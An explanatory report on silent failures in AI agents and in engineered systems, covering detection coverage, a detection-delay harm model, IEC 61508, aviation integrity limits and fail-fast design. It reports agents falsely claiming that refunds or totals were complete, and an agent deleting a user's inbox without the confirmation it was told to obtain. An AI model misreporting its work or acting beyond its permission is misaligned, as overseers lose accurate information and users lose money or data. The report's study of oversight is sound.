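# Silent failure in autonomous AI systems: why confident wrong actions can do more harm than visible errors

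## What counts as a silent failure

A silent failure is a wrong result or action with no sign that anything is wrong. Engineers of dependable computers named the idea long ago, and researchers now apply it to AI systems that act on a user's behalf.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives two examples of an automated airline agent failing to refund a customer. In the first, the agent confirms that $686 is on its way back to the customer's card, but the airline's database holds no refund. The paper calls this a false success, meaning that the agent claims to have completed a task when the recorded state shows otherwise. In the second, the agent says it cannot process the refund because it needs manual approval, and transfers the customer to a human employee. The paper calls this an honest failure. Neither customer has the money, but the second customer and the employee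 both know the refund has not been made. The first customer has no reason to check until the card statement comes, and the airline has no reason to check at all.

The airline's system is a language-model agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. A surrounding program gives the model a list of tools (a database query, a file reader, a refund function), runs whichever tool call the model writes, and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The cycle repeats until the model writes a closing message. That message is also generated text, and nothing in the basic loop checks it against the database. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) show how easily the two can differ. They rigged a tool to return only half the rows of a revenue table, and the agent added up those rows and reported $32,000 as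 the total across all rows, when the correct total was $48,750.

An overseer is the person or mechanism responsible for noticing and correcting a system's errors, such as a supervisor who reads transcripts, a script that reconciles refunds with bank records, or a pilot. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017), a study of Microsoft's Azure cloud, splits this job between an observer, which gathers information about whether the system is failing, and a reactor, which acts on that information. An overseer needs both functions because it can't correct a failure that it doesn't know about or has no power to stop.

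### Faults, errors and failures

The usual technical vocabulary comes from Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, who pull apart three words that everyday speech mixes up. A failure is an event: the service that a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of the error. The chain can stop at any link. A bug in code that never runs is a dormant fault. A corrupted balance in memory is an error, and if a later write replaces it before anyone reads it, no failure follows. (In phrases such as "visible error" the word keeps its everyday meaning, a mistake that comes out.)

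Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by a system's purpose rather than its written specification, because the specification can be faulty too. They accept that this makes failures "subjective and disputable". Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) encountered this problem in *Done Is Not Correct*, where agents designed mechanical parts from written instructions. An engineer on the team, judging blind, disagreed with the automatic grader about 14 of 81 parts. Ten of the disagreements concerned one L-shaped bracket, whose instructions could be read as asking for a base either 40 or 48 millimetres deep. Somebody has to settle which reading is right before anyone can say whether a bracket failed silently.

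The taxonomy sorts failures by what goes wrong (the content or the timing), whether all users see the same thing, how bad the consequences are, and detectability, which is the criterion that matters here. A system may have mechanisms that check the service it delivers. If such a mechanism detects a failure and raises a warning, the failure is signalled. Otherwise it is unsignalled. The mechanism can itself go wrong, by raising a false alarm or by giving no warning of a real failure. Under this taxonomy, the $686 confirmation is an unsignalled content failure.

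### Two opposite senses of "silent failure"

The term "silent failure" can be confusing because Avižienis and colleagues use it to mean that a system delivers no output at all, as when one computer in a network stops sending messages. Engineers sometimes aim for this kind of failure because a computer that sends nothing can't send a wrong number. A fail-silent system is one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all of this kind. Fail-stop design similarly aims for a system that halts instead of delivering wrong output.

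This report uses the newer sense, in which the output arrives but is wrong. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) applies "silent failures" to code from AI agents that passes its tests but leaves out security requirements. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) applies "silent API failure" to a reply from an online data service that looks successful but does not answer the agent's request. An airline chatbot that went dead in mid-conversation would be a silent failure in the 2004 sense but a visible error in the newer one, because the customer is waiting for a reply.

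When nobody is waiting for output, the two senses of silent failure merge. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents in a personal-assistant agent that Wu built and runs. They come from one system and its operators classified them, so they are more useful as examples than as statistics. In the longest incident, a backup to an external disk failed for 60 days. The operating system was also blocking the diagnostic tools that should have shown why, so they returned nothing, and the diagnosis procedure recorded the empty output as normal. Missing output works as a warning only if somebody expects output and can tell whether there was nothing to report or access was blocked.

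So the definition has two conditions. The result or action is wrong, and no signal reaches someone, or some mechanism, able to act on it. Rodrigues and colleagues work with a stricter version, which they write as a probability:

silent-failure rate = Pr(v ∧ d ∧ ¬pass)

Here v means that the agent produced a valid solid that a computer can display, d means that the agent declared the part done, and ¬pass means that the part failed at least one measured check. Their typical case is a part that looks right on the screen but whose ring of bolt holes has the wrong diameter. Requiring an explicit declaration makes these failures easy to count, but it excludes wrong results that come with no claim, such as a corrupted figure in a nightly data feed, which the broader definition includes.

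Wu counts cases in which part of the system registered an error but no person received a usable report of it. This definition is too narrow because some errors produce no signal anywhere, as may well have happened in the refund case, and because a program can sometimes catch an error as well as a person can.

### Right or wrong, flagged or not

Crossing the two conditions gives four outcomes.

| | No warning | Warning |
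|---|---|---|
| **Result right** | Correct result | False alarm |
| **Result wrong** | Silent failure | Visible error |

A silent failure is an error that the warning mechanism misses. The mechanism's detection coverage is the share of errors it flags, or the number of visible errors divided by the number of visible errors plus silent failures.

Refusals don't quite fit the table because they produce no result to grade. But when an agent declines to process a refund, the customer knows the task wasn't done, so the refusal counts as a visible error. The faulty parts in the Rodrigues experiments that the agent never declared done also count as visible errors. If the agent could have issued the refund, refusing harms the customer about as much as a false alarm would.

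Huang and colleagues also have a two-by-two table, but its axes are what the applications using a cloud service detect and what the service's own observer detects. A gray failure occurs when at least one application detects a problem while the observer reports a healthy system. When neither detects a problem, the table records no failure, or at most a minor one that the system is suppressing. The airline customer who has not yet opened the card statement falls into this last category, because neither the customer nor the airline has noticed that there is no refund. A definition of silent failure therefore needs what actually happened as one of its axes, and someone has to establish that independently, for instance by checking the database.

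### What lies next to it

An undetected error that is still inside the system is a latent error in the 2004 taxonomy, and is not yet a silent failure. Whether an error is still inside depends on which system we mean. Avižienis and colleagues allow a "user" to be another program, and they treat a component's failure as an internal error of the larger system. In the revenue example, the data tool failed silently when it returned half a table as if it were the whole. For the person waiting for the total, that was still a latent error, which a row count could have caught. It became the agent's silent failure when the agent reported $32,000.

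A system that degrades slowly is failing silently once its service drops below what its function requires, if no warning has gone out. The standard example is a memory leak, in which a program fails to release memory it no longer needs. At first the system compensates for the leak. Later, users notice that the system is slow while monitoring still shows it as healthy, and eventually it crashes visibly. Late service is enough to count as a failure, because the taxonomy includes timing failures as well as content failures. If the system announces that it is running in a reduced mode, the degradation is not silent.

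A failure can be silent without any intent to deceive, so the false refund confirmation was not necessarily a lie. Wu writes of an observer "being convincingly lied to by the failure itself", but in one of Wu's own cases the misreporting came from a script with no intention to mislead anyone. When a weekly review job failed to get an answer from its model, a fallback script filtered the source text line by line and output leftover headings as if they were a review. It then wrote in its status file that the model had done the work, as it did on every run regardless of what had happened. The output passed casual inspection for weeks. The Avižienis taxonomy treats intent as a property of faults, which can be malicious or innocent, and whether a warning goes out as a property of failures. A system that set out to deceive its overseer would also produce silent failures, and the definition would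 count them, but a silent failure does not by itself show deception.

The remaining case is a correct result reached by breaking the rules. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this "corrupt success". For example, an agent might skip a mandatory policy check and issue a refund to which the customer was entitled anyway. Advani notes that corrupt successes and false successes never overlap, since a corrupt success ends in the correct state and a false success does not. This separation is partly a convention, and an auditor could reasonably call the unapproved refund a wrong action even if the final database is correct. The distinction is still useful because a check of the end state catches false successes but misses corrupt ones. Code that lacks the security requirements discussed in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* is a wrong result rather than a corrupt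 success, however many tests it passes, because those requirements are part of the product.

### Hard cases

Most of the remaining difficulty is in deciding what counts as "reaches" and "able to act". When one component of Wu's system could not find a file, it switched to a mode without filtering and wrote a line about the switch to the log. Nobody read the line, and the unfiltered mode ran for five days. This counts as a silent failure because the signal existed but reached no one.

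The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a far costlier case. In July 2012 a technician at Knight, a trading firm, failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, which left obsolete code in place. From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 e-mails about an error in the order router. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. In the 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, the router sent millions of unintended orders, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

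The botched installation counts as a silent failure up to the opening bell because, although the messages were in the inboxes of people able to act, it was nobody's job to read them. If a designated alarm had sounded and the staff had ignored it, the failure would have been visible and the overseers at fault. The failure was no longer silent once trading opened, and much of the damage came after somebody had noticed it. Senior employees watched a large position build up in one of the firm's accounts but could not quickly work out where it came from.

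Knowing that something has failed is also different from knowing why. For two days Wu's evening digest failed with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", a generic code that didn't show the cause, an exhausted usage quota. Under the definition used here, this is a visible error with a poor diagnosis, because the owner knew there was no digest. Wu classifies it as a silent failure.

A failure is harder to classify when the caveat is buried in a long report, and the text alone cannot settle the question. Advani sorted the closing messages of 1,730 failed conversations by their wording and had to label 361 ambiguous, because they matched the patterns for both success and failure or for neither. When a human reader checked a sample of the messages labelled as clear cases, most of the disagreements with the labels involved messages that mixed assertion and hedging. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement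 to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* describes agents that mention a warning about their data and still give the wrong number. The sensible test is whether readers see the caveat before they act, and whether it is plain enough to affect what they do. A sentence on page 40 that undercuts the figure on page 1 is a warning to a reviewer who has to read every page, but it fails the test for anyone who acts on page 1.

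A failure signalled only to another program is not silent if that program can act on the signal. A payment service that returns an error code to an agent has signalled its failure, because the agent can retry, stop or tell the customer. If the agent confirms the refund anyway, the agent has failed silently. A failure is also silent if it is recorded only in a component that can't affect the outcome. Part of Knight's order system registered that the customers' orders were already complete, but that information never reached the router that was still sending more orders.

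The last case is a controller that still succeeds as it nears its limit. An autopilot that compensates for a growing imbalance keeps the aircraft on course. Because the result is right, this is not a silent failure under the definition, even though the crew may not know how little margin remains. However, if the controller's function includes reporting how much it is compensating, a missing report is itself a silent failure. Otherwise, the silent failure begins when the autopilot can no longer compensate and the aircraft starts to leave its course without a warning.

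## The argument that silent failures are more dangerous, and where it fails

The argument that silent failures do more harm than visible errors is mostly about time. An error that nobody knows about carries on until somebody finds it. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Correcting an error early usually limits the harm it does.
2. Overseers can't check everything, so they mostly check what carries a flag.
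3. Unflagged errors therefore last longer, and in the meantime other work builds on them and the system repeats them.
4. Unflagged errors also make a system's record look better than it is, and people grant more autonomy on the strength of that record.

The conclusion is only that the same error, made by the same system in the same situation, does more harm on average without a warning than with one. A visible error can still be much worse than a silent one. For example, an agent that deletes a customer database in plain view does more damage than one that silently misspells a name in a meeting note. It also doesn't follow that a system that flags nearly all its errors does less harm overall, since it may make many more of them.

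*Look Before You Leap* (2026), which is about checking an agent's actions before they take effect, has an example that comes close to such a matched pair. An agent aims an edit at the wrong place in a file. If the edit fails to apply, the agent gets an error message and can try again, which the paper calls a clean failure. If the edit does apply, it corrupts the file without an error message, and the agent keeps working with the corrupt file. The match isn't perfect, because the clean failure also leaves the file intact, so only part of its benefit comes from the agent knowing that the edit failed.

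Even when two failures are identical except that one is flagged, the silent one can do less harm. If the error would have harmed nobody, a flag that takes ten minutes to read only wastes the reader's time. Overseers can also react badly to a warning, for instance by shutting down a service that people depend on.

### Early correction needs someone who can intervene

Many mistakes in routine work get more expensive slowly. If someone notices the airline's missing $686 refund the same afternoon, an employee issues it and apologises. A month later, the customer may have paid interest on the card balance, and somebody has to find the old conversation.

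Some actions do all their damage at once, though, so checking them beforehand is far more useful than flagging them afterwards. Even with a warning, a company can't recover a payment that a fraudster has already withdrawn or recall a confidential file from a stranger's inbox. A late warning can still help the company tell the people affected and stop the agent from doing it again.

A warning also does little good if the person who receives it can't intervene. In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, let an agent called OpenClaw work on her email and told it to confirm before acting. The Fortune article *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that it deleted her whole inbox without asking. The OECD's AI incident database entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), puts the loss at hundreds of messages.

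This failure was visible as it happened. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post and describes her screenshots, in which the agent's commands appear in the chat as it runs them. One command was to bin everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. Yue asked what was going on and tried to stop the agent from her phone, but couldn't. She wrote that she had to run to her Mac mini.

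The likely cause is the routine compression of a long session. When a session reaches the limit of how much text the model can work with, the program compresses the earlier part to make room. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue thought her inbox was too big for the agent, and in her account the agent lost her original instruction during compression.

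Yue knew about the deletions while they were happening, but she lost the e-mails in the time it took her to reach the computer. Knight Capital's employees faced a similar delay once the market had opened. Flagging an error shortens only the time to discovery, and the harm continues until somebody stops the cause.

Agents can notice their own mistakes and still fail to fix them. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examines long runs in which an agent made at least one mistake. The agent never recovered to solve the task in 69.5% of these runs, and its reasoning never flagged the error in 38.5%. Even if every run without a flag failed, that leaves roughly three in ten runs in which the agent noticed a mistake and failed anyway.

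### Overseers look where the flags are

Nobody reads a thousand transcripts a day, so reviewers probably rely on flags to decide where to look. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) measures something similar in language-model agents overseeing their own tools. The agents treated explicit tool errors as a problem in 91.3% of 936 trials, compared with 58.8% of 374 trials in which a tool returned a plausible wrong value.

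The lower figure probably overstates how well the agents detected wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials in which the tool had worked properly. Timing doesn't explain the gap, since timeouts, where a tool fails to answer, occurred at the same median step as the wrong values, and the agents treated 91.6% of the timeouts as a problem. The experiment provides no direct evidence about human overseers, whose response to a warning also depends on how many false warnings they have received.

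A good objection is that random audits don't depend on flags. Suppose an agent handles 7,000 requests a week and silently gets 35 (0.5%) wrong. An auditor who checks 600 requests at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one error, since 1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. That is enough to show that the company has a problem and roughly how big it is.

On average, however, the auditor will find only three of the 35 errors. The other 32 customers are no better off unless the three cases share a cause that lets the company search for the rest. A random audit of this size measures the error rate well but misses most individual errors. The objection therefore greatly weakens the premise for anyone who only needs to know whether the agent is fit for the job, but not for anyone who cares about individual refunds.

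Auditors can also do better than choosing cases at random. Advani trained simple text classifiers on conversations with known outcomes. For the same amount of human review, the classifiers found 4 to 8 times as many false successes as the best language model used as a judge. Such a classifier is a new warning mechanism, and the errors it catches in time are no longer silent. Its success therefore supports the premise that errors get checked because they are flagged.

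### What happens before anyone finds out

A fault can keep producing errors until someone notices it. If an agent applies an outdated refund rule five times a day, someone who catches the first wrong refund within an hour will usually have only one to correct. After 84 hours, there will be 17 or 18.

Later work can also go wrong because it builds on the error. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* reports that in software engineering, a step was wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step, compared with 3.0% after a correct one. For agents operating a computer, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%. The 1,122 runs in which the researchers identified a first mistake contained 6,967 mistakes, about six per run.

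These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Hard tasks produce mistakes in clusters anyway, so one wrong step may follow another without being caused by it. The comparison also combines mistakes the agent had noticed with those it hadn't. Testing the premise would require comparing these two kinds of mistake while holding task difficulty constant.

However, many unflagged errors are soon noticed because of their effects. A wrong delivery address leads to a complaint, and a bad change to a program may stop it from starting. In the personal-assistant system that Wu runs, people looking at the output caught about 70% of the silent failures, while unit tests, health checks and audits kept passing through most of the incidents.

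This shortens the average delay, but the customer complains only after the parcel has gone astray. Errors that nobody has a reason to complain about can also go undetected. Customers will probably report a refund that is too small, but not one that is too large. The backup in Wu's system could fail for 60 days partly because nobody needed to restore anything from it. How soon an error is discovered this way depends on how quickly it annoys someone, which is only loosely related to how much harm it eventually does.

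### A flattering record

Suppose two agents each handle 1,000 tasks a day. Agent A makes 10 errors and flags half of them. Agent B makes 30 errors and flags 95% of them. A makes a third as many errors as B, but a manager who counts flags sees 5 errors a day from A and 28.5 from B, and concludes that A is almost six times as reliable.

Real systems can fail silently more often than agent A does. *MAESTRO* (2026), an evaluation suite for systems in which several language-model agents work together, classifies 75.17% of the failures it recorded as silent, meaning that the system gave a plausible-looking but unusable answer with no error signal. The rest were explicit, so a log that recorded only explicit failures would understate the failure rate by a factor of about four.

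The manager can correct the record with random audits, which work well here because they only have to estimate the error rate, not find every error. The 600 checks described above would be enough. But the sample has to come from the kind of work the agent will do next. Yue ran her workflow on a test inbox for weeks before she gave the agent the real one, and the published accounts mention no hidden errors in that trial. Her record may have been accurate and still misled her, because the real inbox was much bigger. A trial on a full-size copy would have been a better test.

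This premise has the least evidence of the four. It is easy to show that unflagged errors distort the record, but harder to find documented cases in which people gave a system more freedom because they had missed its errors. Yue's case fits only loosely.

### A model of detection delay

A small calculation with agents A and B shows how much the delay can matter. Suppose that every error costs 10 units for each hour it stands. An overseer corrects a flagged error after 1 hour. An unflagged error waits for a weekly audit, which for simplicity covers every task and finds every error. Because errors occur throughout the week, they wait on average for half of its 168 hours, or 84 hours. If an agent makes N errors a day and flags a share f of them, then:

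harm from one day's errors = N × 10 × [f × 1 + (1 − f) × 84]

For agent A, this gives 5 × 1 × 10 = 50 units of harm from flagged errors and 5 × 84 × 10 = 4,200 from unflagged ones, a total of 4,250. For agent B, it gives 28.5 × 1 × 10 = 285 and 1.5 × 84 × 10 = 1,260, a total of 1,545. B makes three times as many errors as A but does a little over a third of the harm. It could make about 82 errors a day before it did as much harm as A. If A flagged only a quarter of its errors, roughly the share of failures that were explicit in *MAESTRO*, its total would rise to 6,325.

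I could have B win or lose by choosing other numbers, which is

 why it helps to see where the ranking flips:

| Change to the model | Harm from A | Harm from B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,250 | 1,545 |
| The weekly audit misses one silent error in five | 6,350 | 2,175 |
| The audit takes place every 12 hours | 350 | 375 |
| Every error also does 200 units of irreversible harm | 6,250 | 7,545 |
| A raises 10 false alarms a day and B raises 300, at 10 units each | 4,350 | 4,545 |

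Irreversible harm counts against B because it depends on the number of errors, not how long they last. The break-even point is about 135 units of irreversible harm per error, equal to the harm an ordinary error does in 13.5 hours. Errors by an agent that files documents may do much less irreversible harm than that, whereas errors by one that sends payments could easily do more.

B does more harm than A once it raises about 271 more false alarms a day than A does. In the table, B wrongly flags 300 of its 970 correct results, or 31%. That rate is high but not absurd, given that the agents in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials where nothing was wrong. The only harm from false alarms included in the table is wasted time. If false alarms also slowed the overseers of both agents so much that flagged errors waited more than about 12.5 hours, B would do more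 harm than A even without counting the wasted time.

The model's weakest assumption is that the cost per hour is constant. If errors spread, the hourly cost grows and the model understates the harm. For example, if the hourly cost starts at 10 units and grows by 0.1 units every hour, an error found after 84 hours costs 1,193 units instead of 840. If the costliest errors are also noticed soonest, the model overstates the harm from silent failures.

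### Undetected failures in functional safety

Industrial safety engineers have long done a similar calculation. IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, separates dangerous failures that a system's own diagnostics detect from those they miss.

*Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, uses the example of a storage tank. A control system regulates how fast the tank fills. If it fails and the tank starts to overfill, a separate safety system with its own level sensor is supposed to close a shutdown valve. If diagnostics detect a fault in the safety system, technicians typically repair it within a few hours. An undetected fault remains until the next scheduled test or the next time the tank starts to overfill, whichever comes first. If the tank overfills first, the plant discovers the fault only when it needs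 the valve to work.

The standard measure is the average probability of failure on demand, or PFDavg, which is the chance that the safety system turns out to be broken when the plant needs it. Let λ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures per hour and τ the number of hours between tests. Assume that the rate is constant and that each test restores the system to as good as new. The probability that the system has failed by time t after a test is then 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. Averaging over the interval gives:

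PFDavg ≈ (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2

Half the test interval appears here for the same reason as the 84 hours in the weekly audit. A failure can happen at any point between two tests, and on average it happens halfway between them.

Lundteigen and Rausand use a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and a yearly test, so τ is 8,760 hours. The formula gives 0.00876, which means the safety system is out of action without anybody knowing for nearly 0.9% of the time, or about 77 hours a year. If diagnostics detected the same failures and a repair took 8 hours, the figure would be 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8 = 0.000016, about 550 times lower. The formulas in The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) have the same structure. They multiply the rate of detected failures by the time to restoration, and the rate of undetected failures by half the test interval plus the repair time. If the operators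 stop the plant during the repair, a detected failure adds nothing to the risk.

*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, restricts the half-interval formula to systems that face a demand no more than once a year. An agent that handles a thousand requests a day faces demands all the time, so its undetected errors do harm from the start. The reasoning about delay still applies to such an agent, but the probability of failure on demand doesn't.

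The formula also assumes that every test finds every fault. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call this "overly optimistic for many applications", because engineers often can't provoke a real emergency to test the safety system's response. Suppose the yearly test can't reveal a tenth of the faults, and those faults remain until someone replaces the equipment after ten years. The average probability of failure then rises from 0.0088 to about 0.0166. Auditors who read only an AI agent's closing messages would likewise miss any fault those messages didn't reveal, however often they repeated the audit.

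### Wrong position or no position

The distinction is even more explicit in satellite navigation for aircraft, which has one limit for errors without a timely warning and another for loss of service. Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011), an article in the European Space Agency's online encyclopedia of satellite navigation, defines integrity as the trust users can place in the information a system supplies, including its ability to warn them in time. Each kind of operation has an alert limit, the largest position error allowed without an alert, and a time to alert, the longest delay allowed before the alert. Integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit, and calculations often count only errors that last longer than the time to alert. Continuity, covered in Navipedia's *Continuity* (2011), is the probability that a service available at the start of an operation keeps working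 until the end.

The International Civil Aviation Organization's *Annex 10* (2018) allows up to five minutes to raise an alert for an aircraft en route over long distances, but only six seconds during a Category I precision approach, in which the aircraft descends towards the runway on instruments. The permitted detection delay is shorter when there is less time to correct an error.

For the precision approach, the permitted integrity risk is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach, and the permitted risk of losing service is 8 × 10⁻⁶ per 15 seconds. GPS World, a trade magazine, uses 150 seconds for a precision approach. Over that time, the permitted risk of losing service is about 8 × 10⁻⁵, or 400 times the permitted integrity risk. Pilots can break off the approach and climb away if they lose guidance, but they have no reason to do so if they are following a wrong signal.

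En route, the limit on integrity risk, the risk of an unannounced error, is 1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The limit on the risk of losing service runs from 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, depending on traffic density, the complexity of the airspace and whether other navigation aids are available. In quiet airspace, loss of service is allowed to be 1,000 times as likely as an unannounced error. In the busiest and most complex airspace, the limit on losing service is ten times stricter than the limit on integrity risk. A loss of signal there can leave many crews without guidance at once, and knowing about it doesn't give them another way to navigate.

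## Software and hardware built to stop or report when something is wrong

Pilots who lose guidance can break off an approach, and a program that can't do its job properly can also stop. Suppose a small company uses a script to add up each month's bills from its suppliers. This month there are four, for €1,900, €640, €4,200 and €310. One supplier uses a different number format, so the third bill reads "4.200,00". Neither of these two Python functions can read that amount, but they respond differently:

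```python
from decimal import Decimal, InvalidOperation

def total_lenient(bills):
    total = Decimal(0)
    for number, amount in bills:
        try:
            total += Decimal(amount)
        except InvalidOperation:
            pass                  # unreadable, so count it as zero
    return total

def total_strict(bills):
    total = Decimal(0)
    for number, amount in bills:
        try:
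            total += Decimal(amount)
        except InvalidOperation:
            raise ValueError(f"bill {number}: cannot read {amount!r}")
    return total
```

The correct total is €7,050, but the lenient function returns €2,850, so the month's accounts understate costs and overstate profit by €4,200. The first sign of trouble may be a reminder from the unpaid supplier weeks later, after the bookkeeper has closed the month and the owner has made plans for the money.

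The strict function stops with an error that identifies the bill, so it returns no total. The bookkeeper corrects one amount and runs the script again, which delays the accounts by however long that takes.

The strict function also lets its caller, the program or person using the result, either ask someone to read the bill or set it aside and publish a total marked as incomplete. The lenient function's caller has no such choice, because €2,850 looks like any other total.

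But the strict function catches only the errors it checks for. If the supplier had written "4.200", both functions would have read it as €4.20.

### Fail-fast modules and fail-stop processors

The strict function is a small example of fail-fast design. *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) describes how Tandem Computers used this design in its fault-tolerant machines. A fail-fast module either works correctly or detects the fault, signals a failure and stops. It routinely checks its inputs, intermediate results, outputs and data structures. Because a module that hangs can't report anything, each one must also send a regular "I am alive" message or keep resetting a timer that otherwise raises an alarm.

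Gray defines reliability as not doing the wrong thing, and availability as doing the right thing in time. A module that keeps stopping could be reliable but unavailable, so Tandem gave each module a backup. When the first process stops, the second takes over, with at most a short delay for the caller. The system groups operations into transactions, which take effect completely or not at all, so it can undo whatever transaction the first process left unfinished and start it again.

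Stopping a faulty process and switching to a backup works only if the backup doesn't hit the same fault. Gray conjectured that most bugs left in well-tested software depend on rare conditions, such as unusual timing, and disappear on a second attempt. He checked the error logs of a program that ran on several dozen systems, and in 131 of 132 software faults the backup succeeded where the first process had stopped. However, the logs recorded only faults that a process had detected, so a bug that produced a plausible wrong number would not have been counted.

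*Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) sets a stricter standard, the fail-stop processor, which halts on any internal failure before the effects become visible outside it. *Byzantine Generals in Action* (Schneider, 1984) lists two further properties that let another processor take over the work. Other processors can detect that the failed processor has halted, and they can read the part of its storage that survives.

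Real processors don't have these properties, so Schneider shows how to approximate them with several ordinary processors. To survive one failure, the design uses two processors to run the same program and three to hold copies of its stored data. Whenever the program writes to storage, the requests from the two program processors have to match. If they don't, the storage processors reject the write, record a failure and signal both program processors to halt.

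Two processors are enough to run the program because a mismatch only has to show that something is wrong. The stored data needs three copies because other processors must still find the correct value if one copy goes bad. The design compares only what the processors write, since an error that never leaves a processor can't affect anything else.

A fail-fast module depends on its checks recognising the fault. Schneider's design doesn't need to recognise any particular fault, but it assumes that the processors fail independently and that no more of them fail than the design allows for. No finite amount of hardware can remove the limit on the number of failures, because enough of them could disable all the error detection.

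### The arithmetic of duplication

Suppose two copies of a system run as a pair, each independently gives a wrong answer once in 1,000 runs, and the pair stops whenever the answers differ. The probability that exactly one copy is wrong is 2 × 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.001998, so the pair stops in about 2 runs in 1,000. The probability that both are wrong is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, and the error goes undetected only if the two wrong answers match.

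With three copies, the system can deliver the majority answer instead of stopping. This table gives the results for a million runs, on the pessimistic assumption that wrong answers always match:

| Arrangement | Right answers | Stops | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 999,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Two copies, compared | 998,001 | 1,998 | 1 |
| Three copies, majority vote | 999,997 | 0 | 3 |

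Running two copies and stopping when they disagree turns 999 of a single copy's wrong answers into stops, but it also loses 999 right answers because the second copy is sometimes the one that is wrong. Majority voting among three copies recovers those right answers, but it lets slightly more errors through than comparing two copies because any two wrong copies can outvote the third.

Unlike checks written in advance, comparison and voting don't require the designer to foresee what an error will look like. *Design and Analysis of a Fault Tolerant Computer for Aircraft Control*, from the late 1970s, describes a computer designed the same way, with no assumptions about how a unit might fail.

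The table is badly wrong if the copies share a fault. If one in ten of each copy's errors comes from a shared bug that gives both the same wrong answer, about 100 wrong answers per million get past the comparison instead of 1. Two copies of the same program share all its bugs. Gray points out that processors running one program in lockstep will execute any programming bug together and fail in the same way.

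An obvious remedy is to have different people write separate versions of the program. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, each of which had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs and checked the results against another, heavily tested program.

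Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. Program 20 failed on all 323 of the inputs that program 8 failed on, when they would have been expected to share 0.3 failures by chance.

The programmers had made some of the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases.

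A second version was still worth having. From the published tables, the average program failed on 702 inputs in a million, and the average pair failed together on 13. That is a 54-fold reduction, whereas independent failures would have given a reduction of nearly 2,000-fold. Comparing the programs' results would also have revealed some of those 13 joint failures. Each program produced 241 results per input, and a single wrong one counted as a failure, so two programs could fail on the same input with different errors. But if both programs get the final launch decision wrong, comparing their decisions can't reveal the error, because the decision is yes or no and their wrong answers must match.

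These were short programs written by students, and Knight and Leveson don't claim that the result holds for all software. Measuring independence directly takes a lot of testing. A tester needs about three million runs without a joint failure to be 95% confident that two versions fail together no more than once in a million runs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need.

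### Processors that miscalculate

Most software runs on one processor at a time and doesn't check that processor's arithmetic. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a faulty processor at Facebook that caused a program to skip files it should have decompressed. The program first calculated each file's size and skipped any file whose size was zero. One of the processor's cores (the separate calculating units on a chip), core 59, computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. The program therefore skipped some files that had contents, much as the lenient function skipped the €4,200 bill.

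Neither the machine's logs nor its health monitoring showed any sign of the fault. Engineers found it by recording every step on every machine involved, then reduced 430,000 lines of low-level code to 60 lines that reproduced it. Further testing across hundreds of thousands of machines found hundreds of processors with silent faults.

These faults are repeatable, unlike the bit flips that radiation causes. Core 59 gave the same wrong answer every time for 1.1⁵³ and the right one for 1.1⁵². Retrying the calculation would therefore help only on a different core.

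Google had found the same kind of defect. Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Cores that don't count*, call it a fiction that processors are fail-stop, meaning that they halt when they fail. *Unreliability At Scale* (2021), a post on DSHR's Blog, quotes their estimate of a few bad cores per several thousand machines, along with some of the consequences they report. One core made an encryption error that it reversed when decrypting, so the data came out intact on that core but as gibberish on any other. A program that checked its encryption by decrypting the result on the same core would not have detected the error.

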